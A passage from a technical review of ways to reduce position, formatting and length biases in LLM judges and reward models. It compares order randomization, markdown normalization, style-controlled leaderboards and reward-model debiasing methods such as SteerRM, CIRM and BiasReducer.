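A developer can instead judge each pair once and randomize which answer comes first. Over many questions, neither system benefits from its position on average. The expected win rate is the same as with swap-and-average, so its distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor when the systems are close in quality. The same number of calls covers twice as many questions, which is an advantage if the judge has little position bias.

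But each verdict still depends on which order was drawn. In the worked example, the better answer has an 81.8% chance of winning in one slot and a 37.8% chance in the other. Random order is therefore adequate for ranking systems but poor for labeling single pairs.

Flipping a coin for each question can also put one system first more often than the other. If the better system comes first on 55 of 100 questions, its expected win rate in the example is 62.0% instead of 59.8%. Putting each system first on exactly half the questions avoids this without extra judgments.

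For longer lists, a Williams design does something similar. Every item appears equally often in each place and equally often directly after each other item. Four orders are enough for four items:

```
A B D C
B C A D
C D B A
D A C B
```

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied random and balanced orders for judges that accept or reject a series of items in one prompt. They had three judges rate the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Earlier verdicts affected later ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance.

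Li and Ding proved that shuffling the items and averaging the ratings will eventually identify the best item if its lead is large enough. In simulations with six items, a Williams design raised the chance of finding the best one by 1.2 to 3.1 points for a judge that treated the first place very differently from the others. It didn't detectably help a judge that treated all places nearly equally.

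Comparing groups of items was less reliable. In another simulation, two groups had the same average quality on the log-odds scale, but quality varied much more in one. With 150 batches, averaging the ratings favored the more varied group in 98.1% of runs, and a significance test wrongly reported a difference in 54.9%. Using a statistical model of the judge kept that error rate near the intended 5%.

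Because a probability is a curved function of log-odds, two groups with the same average log-odds can have different acceptance rates even if order has no effect, so randomization isn't really the problem here. The plain average is enough to find which group the judge accepts more often, but comparing average quality on the log-odds scale requires the model.

### Predicting which verdicts will change

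A developer could also save calls by swapping the answers only in pairs where the verdict seems likely to change. Shaik and colleagues tried to identify these pairs from the first call alone. They recorded the judge's internal activations just before its verdict and trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the other order would produce a different winner. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B.

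On 534 JudgeBench pairs, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.62 for Llama to 0.85 for the largest Qwen model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair whose verdict changes gets a higher risk score than one whose verdict doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier scored 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a combination of simpler signals, including the judge's stated confidence and the difference in answer length. Without further training, it scored 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons.

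Repeating the first order on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, so the classifier was predicting a real effect of order. But Shaik and colleagues didn't test a rule for when to make the second call, or measure how many calls or how much time such a rule would save. At 0.62, the predictions are barely better than guessing, so a developer would still have to swap most pairs to catch most of the changed verdicts. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which users of closed models don't have.

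### Training the judge on both orders

Developers who train their own judge can try to make it less sensitive to order, so that one call is enough. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) took this approach early, in *JudgeLM*. They criticized swap-and-tie as a compromise that doubles the time without making the judge more reliable. They trained a model on GPT-4's judgments and swapped the answers in the training examples, along with their scores.

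With 3,500 original examples, swapping raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%, but agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Using 10,000 unswapped examples instead improved consistency almost as much, to 78.3%, and raised agreement more, to 78.9%. Adding swapped examples is an easy way to improve consistency when labels are scarce, but even with them, more than a fifth of this judge's verdicts still depended on order.

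Zhu and colleagues also trained a version of their judge that explained its reasoning before giving scores. The gap between verdict changes that favored the first slot and those that favored the second fell from 13.1 to 4.5 percentage points, but consistency rose by less than one point. The gap shrank mostly because the changes were split more evenly between the two slots, so a developer who checked only this gap would have overestimated the improvement.

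Later methods make consistency part of the training objective. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch and adds a loss term that encourages symmetric judgments. *MJ1* (2026) trains a judge for images and text with reinforcement learning, using one reward for a correct verdict and another for consistency across orders. For each training example, the judge writes 32 evaluations, and training adds a version of each with the answers swapped. The idea comes from J1, an earlier text judge that received a reward for being right in both orders.

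Requiring correct verdicts is important because a judge can easily be consistent without judging quality. For example, a judge that always picks the answer with more bullet points will give the same verdict in both orders. Requiring correct verdicts won't remove this habit if the better answers in the training data tend to have more bullet points. A judge trained this way therefore still needs a formatting test, even if it rarely changes its verdict after a swap.

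## Removing formatting before grading

Swapping the order of two answers does not remove a judge's preference for markdown. To remove it, a developer can delete the markup with a script, have a model rewrite every answer in the same layout, or tell the judge to ignore formatting. The first two methods are forms of format normalization, which means converting all responses to a common format before grading.

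These methods treat the following answer very differently. It has a heading, a numbered procedure, a small table and a block of Python code:

```
### Delete old files

1. Stop the server.
2. Run the script.
3. If any old file remains, repeat step 2.

| Folder | Keep (days) | Limit (GB) |
|--------|-------------|------------|
| logs   | 30          |            |
| cache  |             | 5          |

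~~~python
for name in files:
    if is_old(name):
        delete(name)
        count = count + 1
~~~
```

### Stripping the markup with a script

The script reads the raw answer, deletes hash signs, asterisks, list markers, table bars and code fences by fixed rules, and passes the rest to the grader. No model runs, so the cost per response is close to zero. If the script also trims the spaces at the start of each line, the grader gets this:

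```
Delete old files

Stop the server.
Run the script.
If any old file remains, repeat step 2.

Folder Keep (days) Limit (GB)
logs 30
cache 5

for name in files:
if is_old(name):
delete(name)
count = count + 1
```

Removing the formatting keeps every word, but the table no longer shows that 30 is a number of days and 5 a number of gigabytes. The steps are still in order, but they aren't marked as steps, and "step 2" refers to a number that has been removed. The code is damaged most, because Python uses indentation to determine which lines belong together. The original counts only the deleted files. The stripped version isn't a valid program, and a reader could think it counts every file.

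More careful rules prevent some of this damage. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) includes rules for stripping markdown before comparing response lengths. They keep the text inside code blocks, and they leave a pair of asterisks alone when a letter or digit touches the outside of the pair, so 2\*3\*4 is unchanged. But they reduce a link to its visible text, so a grader could no longer see which page an answer cites. If a script removes code fences before bullets, it will also delete the hyphens at the start of lines in a configuration file, because nothing marks those lines as code anymore. Tables need their own rule, such as turning each row into "Folder: logs; Keep (days): 30; Limit (GB): blank".

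To check that removing the formatting kept the content, a program can split the original and the stripped text into words and numbers and compare the sequences, ignoring list numbers. This catches dropped words, lost web addresses and 2\*3\*4 turning into 234. It doesn't catch the loss of indentation or of an empty table cell, so the developer should also check that code still runs and read a sample of the tables.

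Removing markup also leaves much of the style in place, including the answer's length. "Stop the server. Run the script." still reads like a list because it uses short parallel commands with no connecting words. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how recognizable sentence structure can be. They replaced words with their parts of speech and counted short sequences of these labels. From such patterns, their method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source of training responses for 12 models, even though all 12 had since been trained further. Markup symbols may have contributed to some of the patterns, but a script that deletes only markup leaves the grammar intact. A grader that has learned to associate this kind of writing with good answers can still favor it.

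If two versions of an answer become identical once their formatting is stripped, a reward model's format gap between them falls to zero. This happens by construction, so it isn't evidence that the grader now picks better answers. Soumik recommends normalizing the format before comparing models, but none of the nine strategies in the study does this, so the effect of stripping on accuracy remains largely untested. RM-Bench's answers already come in both styles, so a developer could compare a grader's accuracy when both answers are in markdown with its accuracy when both are plain. The benchmark's "normal" score averages these two cases with a third, so any difference between them isn't visible in the published averages.

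### Rewriting every answer into one template

A rewriting model receives the answer and a template, and returns the same content in the template's layout. For the example, it might produce this:

```
Task: Delete old files.
Steps: First stop the server. Then run the script. If any old file
remains, run the script again.
Settings: Keep logs for 30 days (no size limit given). Limit the cache
to 5 GB (no number of days given).
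Code:
for name in files:
    if is_old(name):
        delete(name)
        count = count + 1
```

The rewrite preserves the meaning of the table, the order of the steps and the indentation, and the clipped phrasing is mostly gone. It takes one extra model call per response, in which the model reads the whole answer and writes it out again. A developer who compares ten systems on 500 questions needs 5,000 rewrites, since each one can be used in all nine comparisons that involve that answer. Judging every pair in both orders already takes 45,000 calls, so the rewrites are a modest addition.

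The template must also handle answers that lack some of its fields. *SGHA* (2026), a system for proposing research problems, converts the output of several methods into a common set of fields before judging. It marks missing fields as "not provided" instead of filling them in. This prevents the conversion from adding content, but the judge can still see which method filled in more fields.

A rewriting model may correct errors or add facts. In the example, it might add a warning to back up the files first, and a judge would then credit the answer for advice that wasn't in the original. The same problem made Su's reformatting test hard to interpret.

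Software can check that all numbers, names and lines of code reappear in the rewritten answer, and a second model can look for claims that occur in only one version. Neither check is perfect, so planting known errors in some answers and counting how many the rewriter corrects also helps. If it corrects none of 60 planted errors, it probably corrects fewer than 5% of errors of that kind.

The best evidence that rewriting can preserve a judge's ability to tell good answers from better ones comes from a study of citations rather than markdown. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested how judges respond to source labels and similar displays. In 100 of their pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the plain answer gave a complete chain of evidence and the one with citations omitted or weakened a step. Both human annotators preferred the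 plain answer in 91 of these pairs.

One method had a model reduce both answers to fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts and any missing support. A judge then compared only those fields. All five judges tested this way chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons, and none ever chose the worse one.

These figures may overstate how well the judging step works. The rewriter had to record missing support, so it may have identified the weaker answer before the judge saw either one. The judge can reward only the kinds of quality that a template preserves, and an earlier template that kept only what mattered for correctness could remove the difference in evidence entirely.

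The method also cost more than five times as much as a single judging call and used about four times as many tokens, because it rewrote both answers again for every comparison. With GPT-5.5, 1,000 comparisons cost about $19 to $22. Rewriting each answer once and reusing the result would be cheaper.

Rewriting answers in a standard style helps little if format wasn't the main cause of the grading errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard style, keeping their reasoning. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points and got only two exactly right. Since the researchers had selected these solutions for their large errors, a few grades might have improved on a second grading even without rewriting. The untidy style of the students' work therefore explains few of these failures. The test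 included no solutions that the judge had graded correctly, so it doesn't show whether rewriting would make those grades worse.

### Telling the judge to ignore format

Instructing the judge to ignore formatting leaves the answer unchanged, so no content is lost and the example keeps its table, step numbers and indentation. The instruction only adds some text to the prompt, but the developer has to run content-matched pairs with and without it to check that it works.

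In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to compare policies trained with ten different reward models. They told it to judge only logic, accuracy and depth, "ignoring superficial differences in style, format, or language". For each reward model, they trained one policy normally and another with noisy prompts and responses in varied styles, some of them in markdown. The second policy tended to do worse when its reward model was more sensitive to such changes.

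All these comparisons used the same instruction, so we can't tell from them how much the instruction reduced GPT-5's preference for formatting. That preference could have changed the ranking of the ten policies if it raised some win rates more than others. A judge could also take the word "depth" in the instruction as a reason to reward long answers.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested a formatting warning. Judges chose between a correct mathematics solution in plain text and a wrong one in textbook style. The warning described the bias and told the judge not to penalize poor presentation, adding that "a beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong". The table gives accuracy on 500 pairs. For the last column, the judge gave a verdict, wrote a critique checking it for formatting bias, and then decided again.

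| Judge | Standard prompt | Formatting warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning didn't help any of the three judges. Each did slightly worse, by two to four pairs, which could easily be chance. Claude made only 12 errors with the standard prompt, so it had little room to improve, but Gemma made 44 and didn't improve either. The standard prompt already included instructions to focus on correctness and avoid bias, which may be why repeating this advice at greater length didn't help. Some of the errors may also come from failing to check the mathematics, which a warning about format wouldn't fix.

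Self-critique cut Gemma's errors from 44 to 22, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The gains for the other two judges are less certain. Gemma may have improved because it had another chance to check the arithmetic, rather than because formatting swayed it less, since the standard prompt forbade any explanation while the critique required step-by-step reasoning. Running the same critique on pairs in which both solutions are plain would help separate these explanations. Self-critique also takes three calls instead of one.

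An instruction can stop a judge from preferring one of two equally good answers without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues found such an effect for citations. When the answer with citations was only slightly less specific than the other, GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time with an ordinary prompt. When told to ignore the display of citations, all three commercial judges declared ties on at least 96% of these pairs. Human annotators also declared ties on most of them.

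Stricter instructions also led judges to declare ties on the 100 pairs where the plain answer had clearly better evidence. When one prompt told judges to put correctness first and let them use completeness as a tiebreaker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still declared ties in 28.5% of comparisons, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21%. The strictest prompt required a tie whenever the final answers agreed, even if one had better reasoning. As expected, the share of comparisons in which a judge chose the better answer then fell to between 2% and 15%.

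A milder prompt told judges to ignore presentation unless it changed correctness or added information they needed. With this prompt, all three judges still chose the better answer at least 88% of the time on a separate set of 50 pairs about finance. A developer who adapts the prompt to markdown should likewise specify when formatting still counts, and avoid asking for a tie whenever two answers reach the same conclusion. The citation results may not carry over fully, because a source label, unlike a bullet point, suggests evidence.

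### Asking for reasoning before the verdict

Soumik also recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, again without testing it. The study did test a prompt that required step-by-step analysis before the verdict but didn't mention format. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 80% of the time, down from 88% (its bias score fell from 0.76 to 0.60), and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it about 75% of the time, down from 84% (0.68 to 0.49). Both judges still strongly favored markdown, and the size of the reduction is uncertain because the test used 50 questions.

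With the prompt, Claude's agreement with the labels on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, rose from 74% to 87%, and Gemini's stayed at 83.5%. The prompt needs no extra model call, but the judge has to write more.

But reasoning seems to have made some judges favor longer answers. When Soumik compared answers with padded versions, GPT-4o's bias score for the longer one rose from −0.04 to 0.26 with reasoning, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to 0.06. A developer who adopts this prompt to reduce a preference for markdown should therefore also test for length bias.

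Adding a rubric removed most of the benefit. With reasoning, a five-part rubric and both answer orders combined, the bias score was 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for Claude. One of the five criteria was clarity, which may have led the judges to reward formatting. Soumik didn't test the rubric without that criterion, so this explanation is a guess.

### Requested formats and unfamiliar text

If the user asked for the retention settings as a table, both the stripped example and the template version fail the request. The software should check formatting requirements like this on the original answer before normalizing it. An instruction to ignore formatting needs a similar exception, such as "unless the user requested it".

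Formatting can help even readers who didn't ask for it, so a score based on normalized text probably predicts user satisfaction less well. Soumik's recommendation to normalize before comparing models therefore makes most sense for comparisons of correctness or reasoning.

Normalization may also give the grader text unlike its training data. A reward model that learned mostly from markdown answers may be less accurate on plain ones, even if it no longer favors either answer for its formatting. Zang and colleagues tested something close to this by rewriting the chat answers in RM-Bench in detailed, structured markdown. The rewrite significantly reduced confidence in the better answer for 9 of 26 reward models. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, confidence rose, with an effect size of about half a standard deviation. The rewrite also added detail, so markdown may not be the only cause. The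 results still suggest that no single format suits every grader, and that developers should measure a grader's accuracy in a format before converting all answers to it.

### What a normalized reward leaves unsupervised

During training, a normalized reward has the form

reward = r(x, N(y))

where y is the policy's answer to the prompt x and N is the script or rewriter. If two answers differ only in format and N turns them into the same text, they get the same reward. The policy gains nothing by adding headings, but it also loses nothing by putting a heading over every sentence or leaving a code block unclosed.

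When formatting is removed before grading, the policy's formatting may stay the same or drift. If the more accurate answers in a batch happen to have more bullet points, training will still make bullets more common, because it reinforces whole answers, including their formatting. A developer who watches only the reward won't notice, because the bullets don't affect it.

If a rewriting model also corrects a wrong date, the policy earns a reward for an answer that contained the error. Training could then favor answers the rewriter can easily fix over correct ones. Rewriting also adds a model call for every sampled answer, or eight calls per prompt when training compares groups of eight.

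A judge told to ignore formatting still sees it, so any remaining formatting preference affects the reward. The evidence from Soumik's prompts suggests that much of this preference may remain.

### Grading format as a separate criterion

A developer who wants good formatting can reward it openly:

reward = content score of N(y) + w × format score of y

The content grader receives the normalized answer, and the format grader receives the original. The total is the content score plus w times the format score. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and w is 0.1. A wrong answer with perfect formatting gets a total of 0.1, while a correct answer with the worst formatting gets 1. Using separate calls also prevents good formatting from raising the content score.

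A format score with a small weight can still put strong pressure on the policy, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when answers have equal content scores. That is reasonable if the format score is good, but the policy will also learn the score's flaws. A pass mark would limit the pressure, because all answers with acceptable formatting would get the same credit.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDEval*, developed one possible format score. A strong model such as GPT-4o first rewrites an answer in better markdown, keeping the content the same if possible. Software converts both versions to HTML, the language of web pages, and extracts the tags that mark headings, lists and other elements. The score depends on how many edits would turn one series of tags into the other:

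score = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer series)

In a simplified example where each opening tag counts as one unit, an answer with a heading and a paragraph has two tags. A rewritten version with a heading and a list of three items has five (one for the heading, one for the list and one for each item). Changing the paragraph into a list and adding three items takes four edits, so the score is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2.

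Measured against human judgments, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.791 and an accuracy of 84.1%. The comparison uses only tags, so the wording of the answer affects the score only through the rewriter's choices. A table with wrong numbers can therefore score as well as a correct one, which is acceptable if another grader checks the content.

But the score measures how closely an answer matches the rewriter's choice of markdown. If GPT-4o adds headings where a person would want plain paragraphs, a policy trained on this score will learn to add them too. This problem is more likely to go unnoticed with the prompts in *MDEval*, because Chen and colleagues chose questions that deserve a well-structured answer. A developer would need to add prompts best answered in plain text, such as a request for a condolence message, and check that plain answers score well.

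A judge can also check specific formatting requirements. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* prompts Gemma 3 27B to look only at formatting and compare details such as the number of list items, table rows and code blocks. Individual verdicts were sometimes wrong, but the researchers found the total number of faulty translations reliable enough for their purposes. That accuracy may be enough to monitor how a policy's formatting changes over time. Using the verdicts as a reward is riskier, because training acts on every verdict, including the wrong ones. A program can count rows and list items exactly, so the judge only has to decide whether a table or list suits the question.

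## Correcting the score or the reward model

Format normalization changes the text that the grader reads. A developer can instead leave the responses unchanged and either use statistics to remove the effect of formatting from the results or alter the reward model so that formatting affects its scores less.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model also turns pairwise results into leaderboards, with a strength β for each system in place of a score for each response. To correct for style, an analyst adds terms for the differences in formatting, much as *OSCAR* adds one for position:

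P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z measures how much more of one feature, such as headings or words, A's answer has than B's. Its coefficient γ measures how strongly having more of that feature is associated with winning. A program fits all the βs and γs together, and the leaderboard uses only the βs. This is the same as setting every z to zero, as if the two answers always had the same style.

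Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times, and the only style feature is whether an answer has a list:

| Which answer has a list | Comparisons | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 600 | 60% |
| Both or neither | 300 | 45% |
| Only B's | 100 | 31% |

A wins 526 of the 1,000 comparisons, so an ordinary fit ranks A higher. The log-odds that A wins are about 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8 in the three rows, falling by 0.6 from each row to the next. The fit with style therefore gives γ = 0.6 and β_A − β_B = −0.2. With no difference in lists, A would win 45% of the time, so this fit ranks B higher.

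### Style control at Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this correction for Chatbot Arena, where the voters are people. It uses four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. Each z is a normalized version of

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Dividing the difference by the sum makes it proportional. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. But one heading against none gets the same value as twenty against none, so the correction does not account for how many headings an answer has when the other has none.

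Here is how the overall ranks of five models changed:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

ChatGPT-4o stayed first. With the full correction, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as one of the models that rose substantially. The drops were larger, with GPT-4o mini falling from fourth to eleventh on hard prompts and Grok-2 mini from fifth to thirteenth.

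Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the features are measured in standard deviations, one extra standard deviation of length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one extra standard deviation of all three markdown features together raises it to 52%. When the regression left out length, the three markdown coefficients added up to 0.211 instead of 0.074, so most of markdown's apparent appeal to these voters could equally be attributed to length.

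*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended style control to include the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, from very negative to very positive. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site's search leaderboard returned to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for a new source of votes, including one for a preference for the answer on the left. Arena still publishes style-controlled scores for text, and a staff member added a recent Gemini model to that data set after andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it was missing. Scale AI's competing leaderboard also uses style control, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

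### When better answers are also better formatted

The table of 1,000 comparisons has another possible explanation. Suppose the voters don't care about lists, but A tends to write a list when it can give the steps of a procedure and a vague paragraph when it can't. A's answers with lists then win more often because they are better. The regression would still give γ = 0.6 and move A below B, so A would lose credit for better answers. The votes alone can't show which explanation is right.

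LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Chen and colleagues give the same caution about tone, since more positive answers may also be better.

If A always used lists and B never did, z would be 1 in every comparison between them, and the results would determine only the sum of β_A − β_B and γ, not how much of it comes from quality and how much from style. A leaderboard can still estimate γ from other models whose formatting varies, but only by assuming that lists help A's answers as much as theirs. The search leaderboard gives reason to doubt that one γ fits every kind of question.

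Randomization would separate the explanations. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown. A developer can run such a trial on an LLM judge without volunteers, by stripping the markup from one randomly chosen answer in each pair before judging. Whether an answer has formatting is then partly random. Estimating γ from only that random variation would measure the effect of the markup, provided that stripping it doesn't damage the content.

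### Two scores in one reward model

Regression on a leaderboard comes after the grading is over. A developer who trains a reward model can try to separate quality from formatting during training. Zhang and colleagues did this with two output layers, or heads, on the same model, adapting a design that other researchers had used for length. One head gives a quality score, r_A, and the other a format score, r_D. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum:

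ranking loss = −log σ(r_A(chosen) + r_D(chosen) − r_A(rejected) − r_D(rejected))

This alone wouldn't tell the model which head should hold which score, so they added a second loss. Let n be the number of bold words or list items in a response and ρ the correlation across a batch of training examples:

format loss = |ρ(r_A, n)| − ρ(r_D, n)

Lowering this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with formatting toward zero and the format score's toward 1. After training, the developer keeps r_A and discards r_D. (The paper names r_D as the score to keep, which must be a slip, since its own loss trains r_D to follow formatting.)

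Bold type appeared in fewer than 2% of responses, so many batches had none and their correlation was undefined or unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the training pairs to put responses with bold type in the same batches, and skipped the format loss for batches without any. In one setting, a model trained to ignore bold type scored 84.2% on ordinary chat without the sorting and 98.0% with it.

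The obvious alternative is to delete every training pair that contains bold type or lists. The next table compares the two remedies. The first two columns show how often each model chose the formatted version of otherwise identical responses. The remaining columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, excluding pairs in which only one answer had the formatting.

| Training | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
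|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Both remedies removed the measurable preference, but deletion took away 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell by four to eight points in every category. Deleting a random 57% would show how much of that loss comes from having less data. Deletion would remove little data for a rare pattern such as bold type, but it removes much more for lists because they are common.

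Deletion can also leave indirect preferences in place, such as a preference for thorough answers, which may explain the extra lists in the earlier DPO experiment. The format loss counteracts these too, because it penalizes any correlation between the quality score and the number of list items.

The objection to regression therefore applies here too. If the answers with lists in the training data really are better, an accurate quality score should correlate with lists, and forcing the correlation to zero removes some credit for quality. The win rates of 50.5% and 53.0% at least show that the two-head model didn't penalize the markup itself.

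### SteerRM: switching off features that respond to markdown

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and many developers use one that someone else trained. SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues published in March 2026, adjusts the model's internal calculations as it scores a response, without changing its weights.

It relies on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates this list into a much longer one, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then translates it back. Each entry, or feature, often responds to something a person can recognize. Sun and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features in each layer, on six reward models built from that model. The procedure has five steps:

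1. Run the reward model on both versions of the 500 content-matched pairs.
2. Translate its internal states into features, and average each feature over the tokens of a response.
3. For each feature, subtract the plain version's average from the markdown version's.
4. Rank the features by the mean of this difference divided by its variance, after putting both on a common scale, and select the top ten.
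5. When scoring a new response, set those ten features to zero, translate back, and let the model continue from the result.

Dividing by the variance favors features that respond to markdown in nearly every pair over those that respond strongly in only a few. The search covered only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reproduced the reward models' states poorly in later ones. Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3. One feature in layer 3 responds to the double asterisks around bold text. Another, in layer 1, responds to headings and code blocks. It responds most strongly to software instructions, so removing it may also remove some information about content.

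SteerRM raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the easy pairs, where style favors the right answer, and by 1.0 on the normal pairs. Some loss on the easy pairs is a sign of success, because a reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three kinds of pair. SteerRM closed less than a third of the average accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs, which shrank from about 42 points to 30. Many hard pairs also differ in length, which the ten features don't target.

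The results for two of the reward models show what happened with the alternatives:

| Reward model | Change | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | none | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Skywork | SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Skywork | raw difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Tulu | none | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu | SteerRM | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu | SteerRM with Skywork's features | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |
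| Tulu | raw difference subtracted | 53.9% | 48.6% | 44.4% |

Sun and colleagues averaged the gap between the internal states for markdown and plain text, without an autoencoder, and subtracted this raw difference from the state at each layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5% for the six models. Skywork scored 81.5% on hard pairs but only 20.8% on easy ones, because it now strongly preferred the less elaborate answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

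They conclude that the raw difference mixes formatting with quality and that a sparse autoencoder is necessary. The comparison is too weak to establish this, because subtracting the same vector from a markdown response and its plain-text version leaves the two exactly as far apart in that layer as before. A better baseline would remove only the part of each state that lies along the format direction, so that more is removed from responses where that part is larger.

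Features selected on one model also worked less well on others. Skywork's ten features raised the hard scores of all five other models but lowered average accuracy over the three splits from 69.3% to 66.2%. Tulu's accuracy fell the most, with a ten-point drop even on normal pairs. When features were selected separately for each model, average accuracy was 69.6%.

The number of matched pairs matters more than Sun and colleagues suggest. They consider 100 roughly enough, but Skywork gained only 1.4 points on hard pairs with 100 matched pairs, compared with 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000. Some of the gain may also come from passing the state through the autoencoder, which changed the reward by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, even with no feature removed. Running RM-Bench with that step alone would show how much of the gain depends on removing the ten features.

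### CIRM: fixing neurons at their medians

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, April 2026) describes CIRM, a method that needs no autoencoder. It uses 500 labeled examples from RewardBench to find individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores a new response, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median value across the 500 examples. The labels help to choose how many neurons to set this way for each feature.

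The changes were small. For GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, the method fixed 1.7% of the neurons, and accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. For FsfairX, it fixed fewer than 0.1%, and hard accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. A method that barely changes a model's preferences is unlikely to cause much of the usual loss on easy pairs, which Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids.

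The corrected models were also used to choose training examples for DPO. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, the resulting policies had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval than policies trained with the uncorrected models, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The correction hardly changed the policies' formatting. Gemma 2 9B used an average of 14.8 bold markers per answer before training, 18.6 after training with FsfairX and 18.4 after training with the corrected FsfairX.

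Subtracting one point from FsfairX's reward for every 1,000 characters is much simpler and improved RM-Bench accuracy more, raising it to 59.6% on hard pairs and from 71.3% to 73.0% overall. It also reduced Gemma's bold markers to 15.3, mainly because the answers were shorter, but it lowered the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate in all four combinations. A more flexible length adjustment overcorrected, leaving FsfairX with 59.6% accuracy on easy pairs and 80.1% on hard ones.

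### BiasReducer: editing the final layer

BiasReducer, from September 2026, changes only the reward model's last layer, which multiplies the final internal state h by a vector of weights w. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, train an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder to recognize named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, flattery and emojis. They then calculate C, the covariance between h and each attribute's measured strength, and edit the weights:

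w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

The edit multiplies the covariance between the reward and the attribute, w·C, by 1 − λ, so a λ of 1 removes it completely and a λ of 0.5 removes half. For each attribute, the method uses the λ that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount. This limit is needed because an attribute may covary with quality, which is also a problem for regression and the two-head model.

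The developer learns these edits once, from a data set of about 80,000 labeled pairs and responses rewritten to have more or less of each attribute. For a new data set, the software selects up to four edits using only the responses and their rewards. In 97% of trials, it chose the same edits from a sample of 200 responses from each part of the data as it did from the full set.

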